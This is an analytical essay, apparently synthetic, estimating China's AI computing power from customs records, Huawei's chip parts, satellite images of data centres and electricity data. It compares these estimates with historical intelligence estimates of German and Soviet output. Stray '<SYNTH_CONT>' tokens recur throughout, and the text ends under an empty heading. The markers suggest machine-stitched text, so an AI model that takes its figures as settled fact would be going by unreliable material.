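Much of the disagreement is about which chips smugglers chose. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips in 2025 were from the newer Blackwell generation. For 2024, Zakaria counted Grunewald and Fist's estimate of 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100 equivalents, although about a third of the chips were probably older A100s. Counting them as 103,000 H100 equivalents would lower Zakaria's total for smuggled chips from 452,000 to about 415,000.

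### Two sets of customs records

Estimates from customs records don't rely on dealers or a detection rate. In Juniewicz's comparison, China recorded $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 than Malaysia recorded in server exports to China. Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. Since 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to ship American AI chips, so an exporter there has a reason to mislabel them, while the Chinese importer breaks no Chinese law and can declare them honestly.

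Malaysian officials have caught exporters mislabeling AI servers. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that the sender had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a later shipment of servers that the senders had called electric components.

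At the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases, $1 billion buys roughly 40,000 to 65,000 H100e, so the gap would equal 130,000 to 210,000 H100e. That amount, through one country, would be between a fifth and a third of Epoch AI's median estimate.

Legitimate trade may explain some of the gap. Customs agencies usually record imports by the country that made the goods and exports by their next destination, so a Malaysian-made server sold through Singapore can appear in China's figures for Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for China. Trade categories can also be too broad. Tom's Hardware notes that Taiwan's public data puts cheap notebooks and AI servers under the same heading. But the comparison misses every other route, including Thailand, and shipments that smugglers mislabelled at both ends. Merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often send servers to Hong Kong, then take them over the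 border to Shenzhen.

### Nvidia and the sceptics

In 2025 Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to an opinion article on CyberScoop. The company also argued that illicit trade would burden its business. By 3 December 2026 Huang had changed his mind, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

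The amount smuggled is still in dispute, and both sides have an interest in the figure. Nvidia has reason to prefer a low one, since a high one invites tighter controls on its sales. Grunewald and Fist used their estimate to argue for a larger enforcement budget. These motives are weak evidence of who is right. The American navy's missile estimate was low, which suited the navy, but it turned out to be the closest.

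Sceptics can point out that little of the trade is documented. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade and procurement records and identified 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, plus 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. The shipments come to less than half a per cent of Juniewicz's gap. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow, which is surely right, since it counted only chips named in the records. But as of April 2026 courts had tested few of the larger allegations, and some smuggling attempts fail. In a Florida case that Fortune (2026) describes, prosecutors said 400 A100s reached China, but law enforcement stopped ten supercomputers with H100s and a separate batch of 50 H200s.

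H100e counts may also overstate how useful smuggled chips are. Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them, and ChinaTalk calls it an open question how easily other engineers could repair such a cluster.

More physical evidence would help settle the size of the trade. Around the start of December 2026, the server maker Gigabyte said that it had shipped to Malaysia a server found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips inside, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026). With enough finds like this, estimators could measure the detection rate instead of borrowing a rate from tax evasion. If makers traced 40 servers found in China and ten came from schemes that investigators already knew about, the rate would be about 25%. The finds would have to be a fairly random sample, as with captured tanks, and smugglers could make tracing harder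 by removing the markings. Grunewald and Fist proposed that owners report the serial numbers whenever more than 100 restricted chips change hands or move abroad within three months, which would make tracing much easier.

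## Huawei's chip production

Huawei, the largest Chinese maker in Zakaria's count, does not publish how many AI chips it produces. Estimators therefore work out how many of each part Huawei could get for its Ascend chips, then how many finished chips those parts would make.

An Ascend chip has one or two logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them, which supply the data. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, prints many dies at once on a silicon wafer, and some are faulty. A packaging plant then joins the good dies to the memory and loses a few more chips in the process.

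logic limit = wafers × dies per wafer × share that work ÷ dies per chip

memory limit = memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip

finished chips = the smaller limit × share that survive packaging

The scarcest component limits how many AI chips Huawei can make. If that component is memory, an estimate of total production can be accurate even when the estimate of wafer supply is badly wrong.

### Wafers and dies

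The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Roughly 80 dies of that size fit on a standard wafer, allowing for waste at the edge. The number that work is harder to know. Defects fall fairly evenly across a wafer, so larger dies are more likely to contain one, and the share of good dies falls exponentially with area. In a 2026 report on Huawei, Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of small phone chips (137 square millimetres) work, which implies 12% for a die of 800 square millimetres. On the same assumption, about 18% of 910C dies would work, so a wafer would yield 14 good dies, enough for seven chips.

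If 80% of the phone chips worked, the wafer would yield 27 good dies, almost twice as many as at 70%. Outsiders do not know SMIC's real percentages.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues argued in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that this uncertainty hardly mattered, because SMIC could make more dies than Huawei could use. They estimated SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and thought that 20,000 or fewer would yield "millions of Ascend die per month". That figure is too high, since 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of this size even if every one works. They may have meant millions per year. At 14 good dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would yield 3.4 million dies a year, enough for 1.7 million 910Cs, so the error doesn't change their conclusion.

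### Memory

Each 910C carries 128 gigabytes of memory in eight 16-gigabyte stacks. According to Patel and colleagues, China had obtained 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs before packaging losses. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million shipped in the month between the announcement of US memory controls on 2 December 2024 and the date they took full effect.

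For 2026, Patel and colleagues expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. For the same year, Erich Grunewald assumed about 7 million stacks and forecast about 590,000 910Cs. Seven million stacks would be enough for 875,000 chips, so his figure implies that about a third of the memory is lost or goes elsewhere. With the same losses, 2 million stacks would make about 170,000 chips, so the choice of stack supply alone changes the estimate by a factor of 3.5.

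Epoch AI tried to work out how much of the foreign stockpile was left at the start of 2026. It assumed that 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It also assumed that Huawei had since finished 300,000 chips of the older 910B model, which has half as much memory, and 610,000 910Cs. Together these hold as much memory as 760,000 910Cs, so

910Cs still possible = 10.4 million × share that survive packaging ÷ 8 − 760,000

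Epoch AI's packaging figure of 80% gives 280,000 more chips. A figure of 70% would give 150,000, and 90% would give 410,000. The krypton estimate of Soviet plutonium was similarly sensitive to its inputs.

Smuggled memory adds another 150,000 910Cs to the estimate. Epoch AI looked at two distributors of Samsung memory whose monthly revenue had jumped, attributed all revenue above the usual level to smuggling, and converted it to gigabytes at an assumed $15 each. It calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues, who had exposed this trade, thought it had stopped by September 2025 because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal, but they did not think all memory smuggling had ended.

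### The dispute over 2025

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei's production capacity for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000" (Reuters, *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, 2025). This was an upper limit on capacity, but Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported it as a forecast of "just 200,000" chips.

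Most later estimates are about four times as high. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports the count by the market research firm IDC. Bloomberg, as quoted on the blog of the engineers' society IEEE ComSoc, reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, about double its 2025 output.

| Estimate for 2025 | Chips | What it counts |
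|---|---|---|
| Kessler | up to 200,000 | capacity to make Ascends |
| Bloomberg | about 300,000 | 910Cs only |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | all Ascends made |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | all Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs |
| IDC | 812,000 | AI chips shipped |

The last three estimates agree within 2%, but Epoch AI mainly combines other analysts' counts. IDC and SemiAnalysis, where Patel works, may also get information from some of the same suppliers. Despite the similar totals, Patel's figure for the 910C is more than twice Bloomberg's.

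Huawei's revenue offers a rough check on these estimates. Wu's *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026* puts the company's 2025 AI chip sales at $7.5 billion. If Huawei had sold only 200,000 chips, the average price would have been $37,500, close to the $40,000 that Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's far more powerful B300. If it had sold 812,000, the average would have been about $9,200. At $20,000 each, Epoch AI's guess for a newer Ascend chip, it would have sold 375,000. Total sales of only 200,000 therefore look very unlikely, but revenue alone isn't enough to tell whether the total was 400,000 or 800,000.

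Later disclosures explain much of the gap. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had unknowingly made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei. According to a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, the Chinese design firm Sophgo ordered the dies as if they were for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. By Patel's figures, the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2024 and 2025 contain roughly 2 million dies, and Huawei would have needed about 2.5 million to allow for packaging losses. The TSMC dies could have covered both years even if SMIC had made none.

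An honest estimate of what China could make by itself would therefore have been far below what Huawei shipped. This supports Epoch AI's suggestion that the Commerce Department counted only all-Chinese chips, but the department's figure doesn't fit that explanation well. CXMT had barely started making HBM in 2025, so a count of all-Chinese chips should be close to zero. Counting every chip with Chinese dies, whatever its memory, would give well over a million, based on Patel's estimate of SMIC's output.

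The figure of 200,000 makes sense if SMIC gave Huawei few wafers. At seven chips a wafer, with a fifth of them lost in packaging, that output would take about 3,000 wafers a month, or 7% of SMIC's advanced capacity. Patel and colleagues say that SMIC gave Ascend dies a relatively low share because phone chips were better business. Whether the figure is right therefore depends on how SMIC divides its wafers among customers, which outsiders can't see.

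Six months after Kessler's testimony, the White House was using a much higher estimate. A December 2025 letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cites a Bloomberg report that White House officials expected Huawei's capacity for the 910C to reach "a few million" in 2026. The estimate was one reason for letting Nvidia sell its H200 to China, a decision the committee's chairman opposed. Three million 910Cs would need 24 million memory stacks, nearly twice as many as China had stockpiled. "A few million" is more plausible as the number of dies SMIC could make.

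Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 430,000 910Cs in 2026. If that is right and "a few" means three, the White House figure is about seven times too high, while Kessler's was about four times too low if it referred to total output. Each figure suited the policy its source was defending. The committee's 2026 report still repeats Kessler's figure, a few pages before it describes the TSMC dies.

Definitions cause smaller disagreements too. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million "high-end" AI chips in 2026, up 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese cards that year. Some reports count dies instead of chips. The Bloomberg report that IEEE ComSoc quotes also gives a figure of up to 1.6 million Ascend dies for 2026, including existing stock, which is enough for only 800,000 910Cs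 at two dies each.

### The Ascend 950

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025, because foreign memory would run out. They considered slower kinds of memory but thought them unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei seems to have used slower memory anyway.

Its new chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions. The 950PR handles the first stage of answering a request, when the chip reads the user's text. This stage takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic, so slow memory does less harm. The 950DT has faster memory for writing the answer and for training. Here is how Epoch AI gets to 1.5 million chips for 2026:

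| Chip | Source of memory | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| 910C | foreign stockpile and smuggling | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the total depends on what kind of memory the 950PR has. Huawei calls it HBM of its own design. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to ordinary low-power memory, partly because in a picture said to show the chip, the memory is too far from the dies to be HBM. If Huawei is right, 750,000 chips would hold as much HBM as 6 million of the older stacks, three times what Patel expected CXMT to make in the whole year. That would mean outsiders had badly underestimated Chinese memory production.

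Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. But the 750,000 in the first row is also a reported Huawei plan, so the total is not fully independent of the Journal's figure.

The estimate in the Chinese HBM row depends heavily on assumptions about timing. Epoch AI started from a forecast that CXMT would raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. It assumed that CXMT would reach 30,000 only in December, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Without these two assumptions, the estimate would be almost a million instead of 240,000.

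Redesigning the dies also helped Huawei. The 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Under the same assumption about defects, a wafer would yield about 50 good dies, enough for 25 chips, compared with seven for the 910C. Each 950 provides about 0.5 H100e, against 0.8 for the 910C, but a wafer would still supply about twice as much compute.

Huawei's output includes weaker chips, so a rise in the number of chips can overstate the rise in compute. Patel's 805,000 chips for 2025 come to nearly 600,000 H100e if a 910B is worth half a 910C, and Epoch AI's 1.5 million come to 880,000. From Patel's figure to Epoch AI's, the number of chips would rise by almost 90% but compute by only about half. Counting a 910C as 0.8 H100e is also too high for some work, because the chip has no special hardware for 8-bit arithmetic and Epoch AI rated it on 16-bit operations.

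Huawei's own announcements in autumn 2026 set a minimum for its 910C production. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes, which are clusters of 384 linked 910Cs. A year earlier, the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2025) reported more than 300. Huawei had therefore installed at least 384,000 910Cs in supernodes by September 2026, up from about 115,000. That total is compatible with all the estimates for 2025, including Kessler's, because it covers about a year and a half and leaves out chips in ordinary servers.

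Less information is available about the 950. TechNode reports that 950-based supernodes are in commercial use but does not give a number. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand, which is consistent with a parts shortage but does not show which part is short. Huawei also moved the training version of its next chip, the 960, forward by three quarters to early 2027, so forecasts based on the old schedule may be out of date.

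### Could serial numbers settle it?

The estimates above are based on parts, market surveys and company statements, as far as their publishers describe them. Serial-number analysis gave much better figures for German tanks, and chips also carry markings. Makers commonly print a part number, batch code and date code on the package, and many also burn an identifier into each die that records its batch, wafer and position on the wafer.

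If Huawei numbered its chips consecutively, the formula used to estimate German tank production from serial numbers could also estimate Huawei's output. With 20 randomly chosen chips, its typical error would be about 5%, far less than the disagreement among estimates of Huawei's 2025 production. With one chip, the typical error would be 58%.

Such a sample is much harder to get in peacetime, when there is no captured equipment to examine. Ascend chips sit in the data centres of fairly few customers, and by September 2025 Huawei's first 300 supernodes had gone to just over 20 of them. The 384 chips in a supernode may well come from a few neighbouring batches, in which case an analyst would learn little more from reading all their identifiers than from reading one. Analysts may also be able to sample chips by renting them. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster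 cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei planned to open the service to customers outside China on 30 November. A customer could in principle read the chips' identifiers through software, but Huawei can hide or scramble them, and its cloud may not have a typical mix of chips.

It is also unclear which products the serial numbers would cover. If SMIC numbers its batches in one sequence for the whole factory, the series would include phone chips and other customers' orders. Estimates based on die numbers would also not reflect the memory shortage, much as counts of V-1 parts missed the shortage of sheet metal that held up assembly. An analyst would need the numbers on the finished packages, which are the easiest for Huawei to randomise. The TSMC dies may also carry a separate series, because Sophgo ordered them under its own name.

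A teardown, in which a laboratory opens a chip, can show who made its parts. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the research firm TechInsights found that the main components of Huawei's 910C chip came from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. This showed that Huawei's output in 2025 was a poor guide to what Chinese factories could make.

More teardowns of Huawei's 910C chips could test Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled memory, its most speculative input. The stockpiled memory was mostly an older type, HBM2E, and Epoch AI assumes that the smuggled memory was newer, either HBM3 or HBM3E. On its figures, about a quarter of the 910Cs that Huawei made by the end of 2025 should contain the newer type. If those figures were right, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance of finding no newer memory in 20 randomly chosen chips, so that result would mean the smuggling estimate was almost certainly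 too high.

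## Data centres seen from above, and hidden ones

Chips made by Huawei and chips smuggled in both end up in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and cooling. The largest are easy to see in commercial satellite pictures, so a third way to estimate compute is to find data centres and work out how many chips each one could hold.

### From megawatts to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the building has to get rid of it. The cooling equipment outside therefore shows roughly how much power the computers inside can use. Analysts identify each cooling unit in the pictures, measure it and estimate how much heat it can remove.

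IT power = number of cooling units × heat that each can remove

chips = IT power × share of racks in use ÷ power per chip

IT power is the power used by the computers, excluding cooling and lights. Power lines give a cruder check. An ordinary American feeder line carries about 6 megawatts, so a site that needs 100 megawatts must have a high-voltage line. The line's capacity gives only an upper limit on the site's power use, since the line may also serve other customers or buildings not yet built. Permits and company documents can confirm the details.

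According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip including a share of the server's processors, memory and fans. At that rating, 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. In practice they average closer to 100 megawatts, because even heavy jobs use about 80% of the rating. Cooling adds another 30 to 110%.

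### Huawei's site at Horinger

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated its compute for Epoch AI from satellite pictures and public documents. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the northern zone because its buildings have few cooling towers, and modern AI servers, which pack in more than ten times as much power as the industry average, need a lot of cooling. They counted four buildings in the other two zones, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers.

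Epoch AI then looked for signs that the buildings were working. One picture appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, some of the fans have coloured blurs around them, which suggests they were spinning, because satellite cameras usually record each colour at a slightly different moment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives start dates of June 2025 for the first building, May 2026 for the second and August 2026 for the third, with the fourth expected to start in December. It lists only seven high-resolution pictures, so a building could have started some time before the picture that showed it working.

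The pictures don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye took the mix from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in the three working buildings, which use about 170 megawatts. At 0.76 H100e per 910C, the site has 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

The top of that range is 3.9 times the bottom. Zakaria's range for the whole of China is narrower, with a top 2.7 times the bottom, although nobody can see most of the chips in that total. The Horinger range is wide partly because owners may install spare cooling, which would make the 286 megawatts too high. Epoch AI also assumes the racks are 76% full, a rate reported for the whole Horinger New Area and not for Huawei's own buildings. The third building accounts for 83 megawatts, nearly as much as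 the other two together, so a mistake about its cooling equipment would change the estimate a lot.

The estimate also can't confirm how many chips Huawei makes, because it uses the sales figures as an input. Huawei's announcement that it had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes by September provides a more independent check. If all of Horinger's 910Cs are in supernodes, they fill about 270 of them, which is a lot for one campus but believable for the company's flagship.

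The type of chip matters nearly as much as the power. The table shows how much compute the same 170 megawatts could run with three kinds of chip, using Parshall's server ratings for the two from Nvidia:

| Chip | Kilowatts per H100e | Compute from 170 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Horinger's Ascends | 2.1 | 81,000 H100e |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.28 | 133,000 H100e |
| Nvidia B200 | 0.8 | 210,000 H100e |

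The chips at Huawei's own site are presumably Huawei's. But an analyst who knew the exact power of a site that might hold smuggled Nvidia chips could still misestimate its compute by a factor of 2.6.

Horinger has about 7% as much compute as Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, the share could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. The comparison will soon be out of date, because the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, which would be less than 3% of the record if the doubling continues.

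Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Together the three might hold 250,000 H100e. IFP's estimate implies about 3.5 million H100e inside China at the end of 2026, so the three largest known sites would hold less than a tenth of that total. Adding up known sites is therefore a poor way to estimate the national total.

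### How small a site can outsiders find?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well outsiders can locate AI chips, because inspectors would need to know where the chips are to enforce proposed international agreements limiting the training of advanced AI. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Company records link 15.7 million chips to an owner, though not always to a building. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners Epoch AI could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

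They write "chips", but they almost certainly mean H100e, since the figures match Epoch AI's totals in that unit.

Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. This is based on a test of Joshua Clymer's open-source program, which decides from a picture whether a building is a data centre. The program recognised every site above 10 megawatts, and the four it missed used between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one test can't show how small a site a determined agency could find.

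There is a physical reason for a threshold near 10 megawatts. Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, and a site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size, just 3% have a cooling tower, so a small building with a whole row of them is unusual. Smaller sites have more ordinary equipment, and there are more buildings to check:

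| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 megawatts | rows of cooling towers | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 megawatt | units like those on hospitals and hotels | between the other two rows |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 megawatts | nothing distinctive | 10,000–30,000 |

The counts leave out buildings that nobody has labelled as data centres. The megawatt threshold also corresponds to different amounts of compute depending on the chips. A 10-megawatt site would hold fewer than 5,000 H100e at Horinger's 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, but more than 12,000 with B200s. As chips become more efficient, more compute will fit below the threshold.

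All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. A hidden site could have about as much compute as Horinger, but this is less likely if it used Chinese chips, since Ascend chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s would need more than 200 megawatts.

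### Looking at the electricity grid

Developers can also split a training run between many small sites that periodically exchange their results. Parshall asked whether the United States could find such sites from electricity data. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the most that a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would let an owner keep in an unregistered cluster.

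With cooling, a site that size draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households and far too much for one house. Only 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts, and most of those use much less at night, while a training site draws power around the clock. Analysts measure this steadiness by the load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5.

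Parshall looked for load factors above 0.9 among buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts, about twice the draw of the smallest site. Six of 796 measured buildings qualified, as did about 8 of 492,000 buildings in a national model. If the first rate held for all 492,000, inspectors would have about 3,700 buildings to visit. The true number is uncertain because the measured buildings aren't a representative sample and the other figure comes from a model, but even 3,700 visits would be feasible.

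Utilities have found loads smaller than the smallest AI site would draw. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of such a site's draw. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing some 850 gigawatt-hours a year at about 4,000 sites. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

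Some AI sites would not stand out in the power data, and inspectors would have to visit candidate buildings. Parshall estimated how many visits would give a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a covert network. In many scenarios the answer was of the same order as the 30,000 or so inspections that the American workplace-safety agency makes each year. A simplified calculation shows why inspectors don't have to visit every building. If they visit a random share f of the candidates and the network has n sites,

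chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a network has 100 sites, visiting 3% of the candidate locations gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it has ten, the same chance requires visiting 26%. But with fewer sites, each must be larger to provide the same total compute. Training a model with 10²⁷ operations at one site within two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, well above the threshold for detection by satellite.

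Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about electricity data. They write that a load of 100 kilowatts is lost among millions of ordinary commercial customers. By Parshall's count, fewer than a million American buildings average 25 kilowatts, and very few have such a steady load. Parshall's argument is stronger for a country whose utilities hand over their data, but the study covers only the American grid and excludes sites that generate their own power. A foreign government would not normally have a rival's meter readings, so the method can help to enforce an agreement but is of little use for estimating a rival's compute without an agreement.

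### Following the chips instead

Inspectors have more buildings to search as sites get smaller, but only a few factories make advanced chips. Three companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, TSMC makes nearly all the advanced logic dies, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore favour tracking every new chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a data centre that inspectors monitor. If tracking worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began.

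Tracking chips would also remain practical for longer than searching for buildings. Better algorithms steadily reduce the computing needed to train a dangerous model, so a search would have to look for smaller and smaller sites, while each chip would be no harder to track.

TSMC knew who had ordered the dies that went to Huawei but not where they ended up, so the records would have to follow each chip until someone installs it. For Chinese-made chips, Huawei and SMIC would keep the first records, and outsiders would need a way to check them. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement.

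### How much could stay hidden

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much AI compute China could hide in a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres. If China started preparing a year before the deal and the United States carried out its side competently, the group estimated that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence.

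Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped to write the scenario, explains that most chips are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide. The customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC can be used to trace most of the others, and the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips. The post puts the hidden share at 1.5%, roughly the top of the group's range. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of a podcast interview about the plan says that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

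Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million existing H100e to remain unaccounted for. That is 5% of today's world total, which makes the range look optimistic, but it would be 0.5% of the roughly 200 million H100e that the scenario assumes will exist by the start of 2029.

The group's range, a small percentage of 200 million H100e, is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The upper figure equals Zakaria's estimate of all the compute China had access to, including rented chips. The scenario's hidden project has about 500,000 H100e. The group argues that a project that size would progress slowly because the declared ones would have hundreds of times as much compute, and Astral Codex Ten reports that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. One reader objected that a secret project could use the algorithms that the agreement forbids to everyone else. The group replied that this is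 why the plan lets declared compute grow while limiting new algorithms, since algorithms, unlike chips, can leak to a secret project.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its compute, as well as the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. The first declaration is a serious difficulty because Zakaria's ranges for chips inside China add up to between 1.1 and 3.0 million H100e, and China could declare any total in that range without contradicting the estimate. Checking a declaration to within 1% would take factory and sales records that outsiders don't have.

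Friedman also asks who would judge the evidence. The group's estimate concerns unambiguous evidence, and a government might well have strong suspicions long before it had such evidence. American air force officers kept suspecting hidden missiles even when the photographs showed none. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the plan and remain substantially uncertain.

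## How large the errors were, and which way they went

Nobody can yet check estimates of China's hidden or total compute, but most estimates in the historical cases can be compared with a true figure. The table lists the main ones. An error factor above 1 means the estimate was too high.

| Case | Estimate | True figure | Error factor | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German arms production: tanks, August 1942 | 1,550 | 342 | 4.5 | prewar output, equipment tables |
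| The same | 327 | 342 | 0.96 | serial numbers |
| German arms production: tyres a month, 1943 | 900,000–1,200,000 | 186,100 | 4.8–6.4 | several, without serial numbers |
| The same | 175,500 | 186,100 | 0.94 | serial numbers |
| German arms production: Red Army, June 1941 | 2 million men | over 5 million | under 0.4 | German staff estimate |
| Soviet bombers and missiles: heavy bombers, about 1960 | 700–800 | 150 | about 5 | factory floor space, learning curve |
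| Soviet bombers and missiles: ICBMs, 1961 | up to 500 | 4 | up to 125 | what factories could build |
| The same, revised September 1961 | 10–25 | 4 | 2.5–6 | satellite photographs, a spy |
| Soviet bombers and missiles: ICBMs, mid-1964 | 205–235 | 209 | 0.98–1.12 | satellite photographs |
| Soviet bombers and missiles: ICBMs, mid-1970, forecast in 1964 | 400–700 | 1,371 | 0.29–0.51 | assumed Soviet aims |
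| Soviet nuclear material: warheads, 1986 | about 33,000 | 40,700–45,000 | 0.73–0.81 | public estimates |
| Soviet nuclear material: enriched uranium, 1993 | under 600 tonnes | over 1,200 tonnes | under 0.5 | public estimates |
| Soviet military spending: 1980 | 94 billion roubles | 49–166 billion | 0.57–1.9 | counted forces, estimated prices |

Five of the thirteen estimates were clearly too high, four were clearly too low and three were within 12% of the truth. The remaining one, of military spending, can't be classified because nobody knows the true figure well enough. The factor of 125 is so large largely because the true number was only four. Historians also tend to write about estimates that were badly wrong or surprisingly right, so a typical estimate was probably less extreme than these.

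For the present cases there is only the range that each estimator gave:

| Case | Estimate | Stated range | Top ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's total AI compute (Zakaria) | 2.8 million H100e | 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million | 5.5 |
| Chinese-made chips, mostly Huawei's (Zakaria) | 904,000 H100e | 560,000–1.1 million | 2.0 |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre (Cottier and Bye) | 81,000 H100e | 36,000–141,000 | 3.9 |
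| Compute China could hide under an agreement (AI Futures Project) | – | 0.1–1.4% of the world's (80% range) | 14 |

Zakaria's range allows for error factors between 0.58 and 1.56. If we exclude military spending and the estimates that used serial numbers or photographs, only the warheads in the historical table fall between those limits. This is a reason to think the true figure is more likely to fall outside 1.8 to 4.8 million than a 90% range implies. It doesn't prove the range is too narrow, since Zakaria had Nvidia's accounts to work from and the air force had nothing like them for Soviet bombers.

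Some of the uncertainty is only about definitions. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, sellers had delivered about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, but only 16 million were running if chips take three months to go into service. Both figures could be correct, but the first is 25% higher than the second, a larger gap than the error in the best historical estimates.

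### What the better estimates had in common

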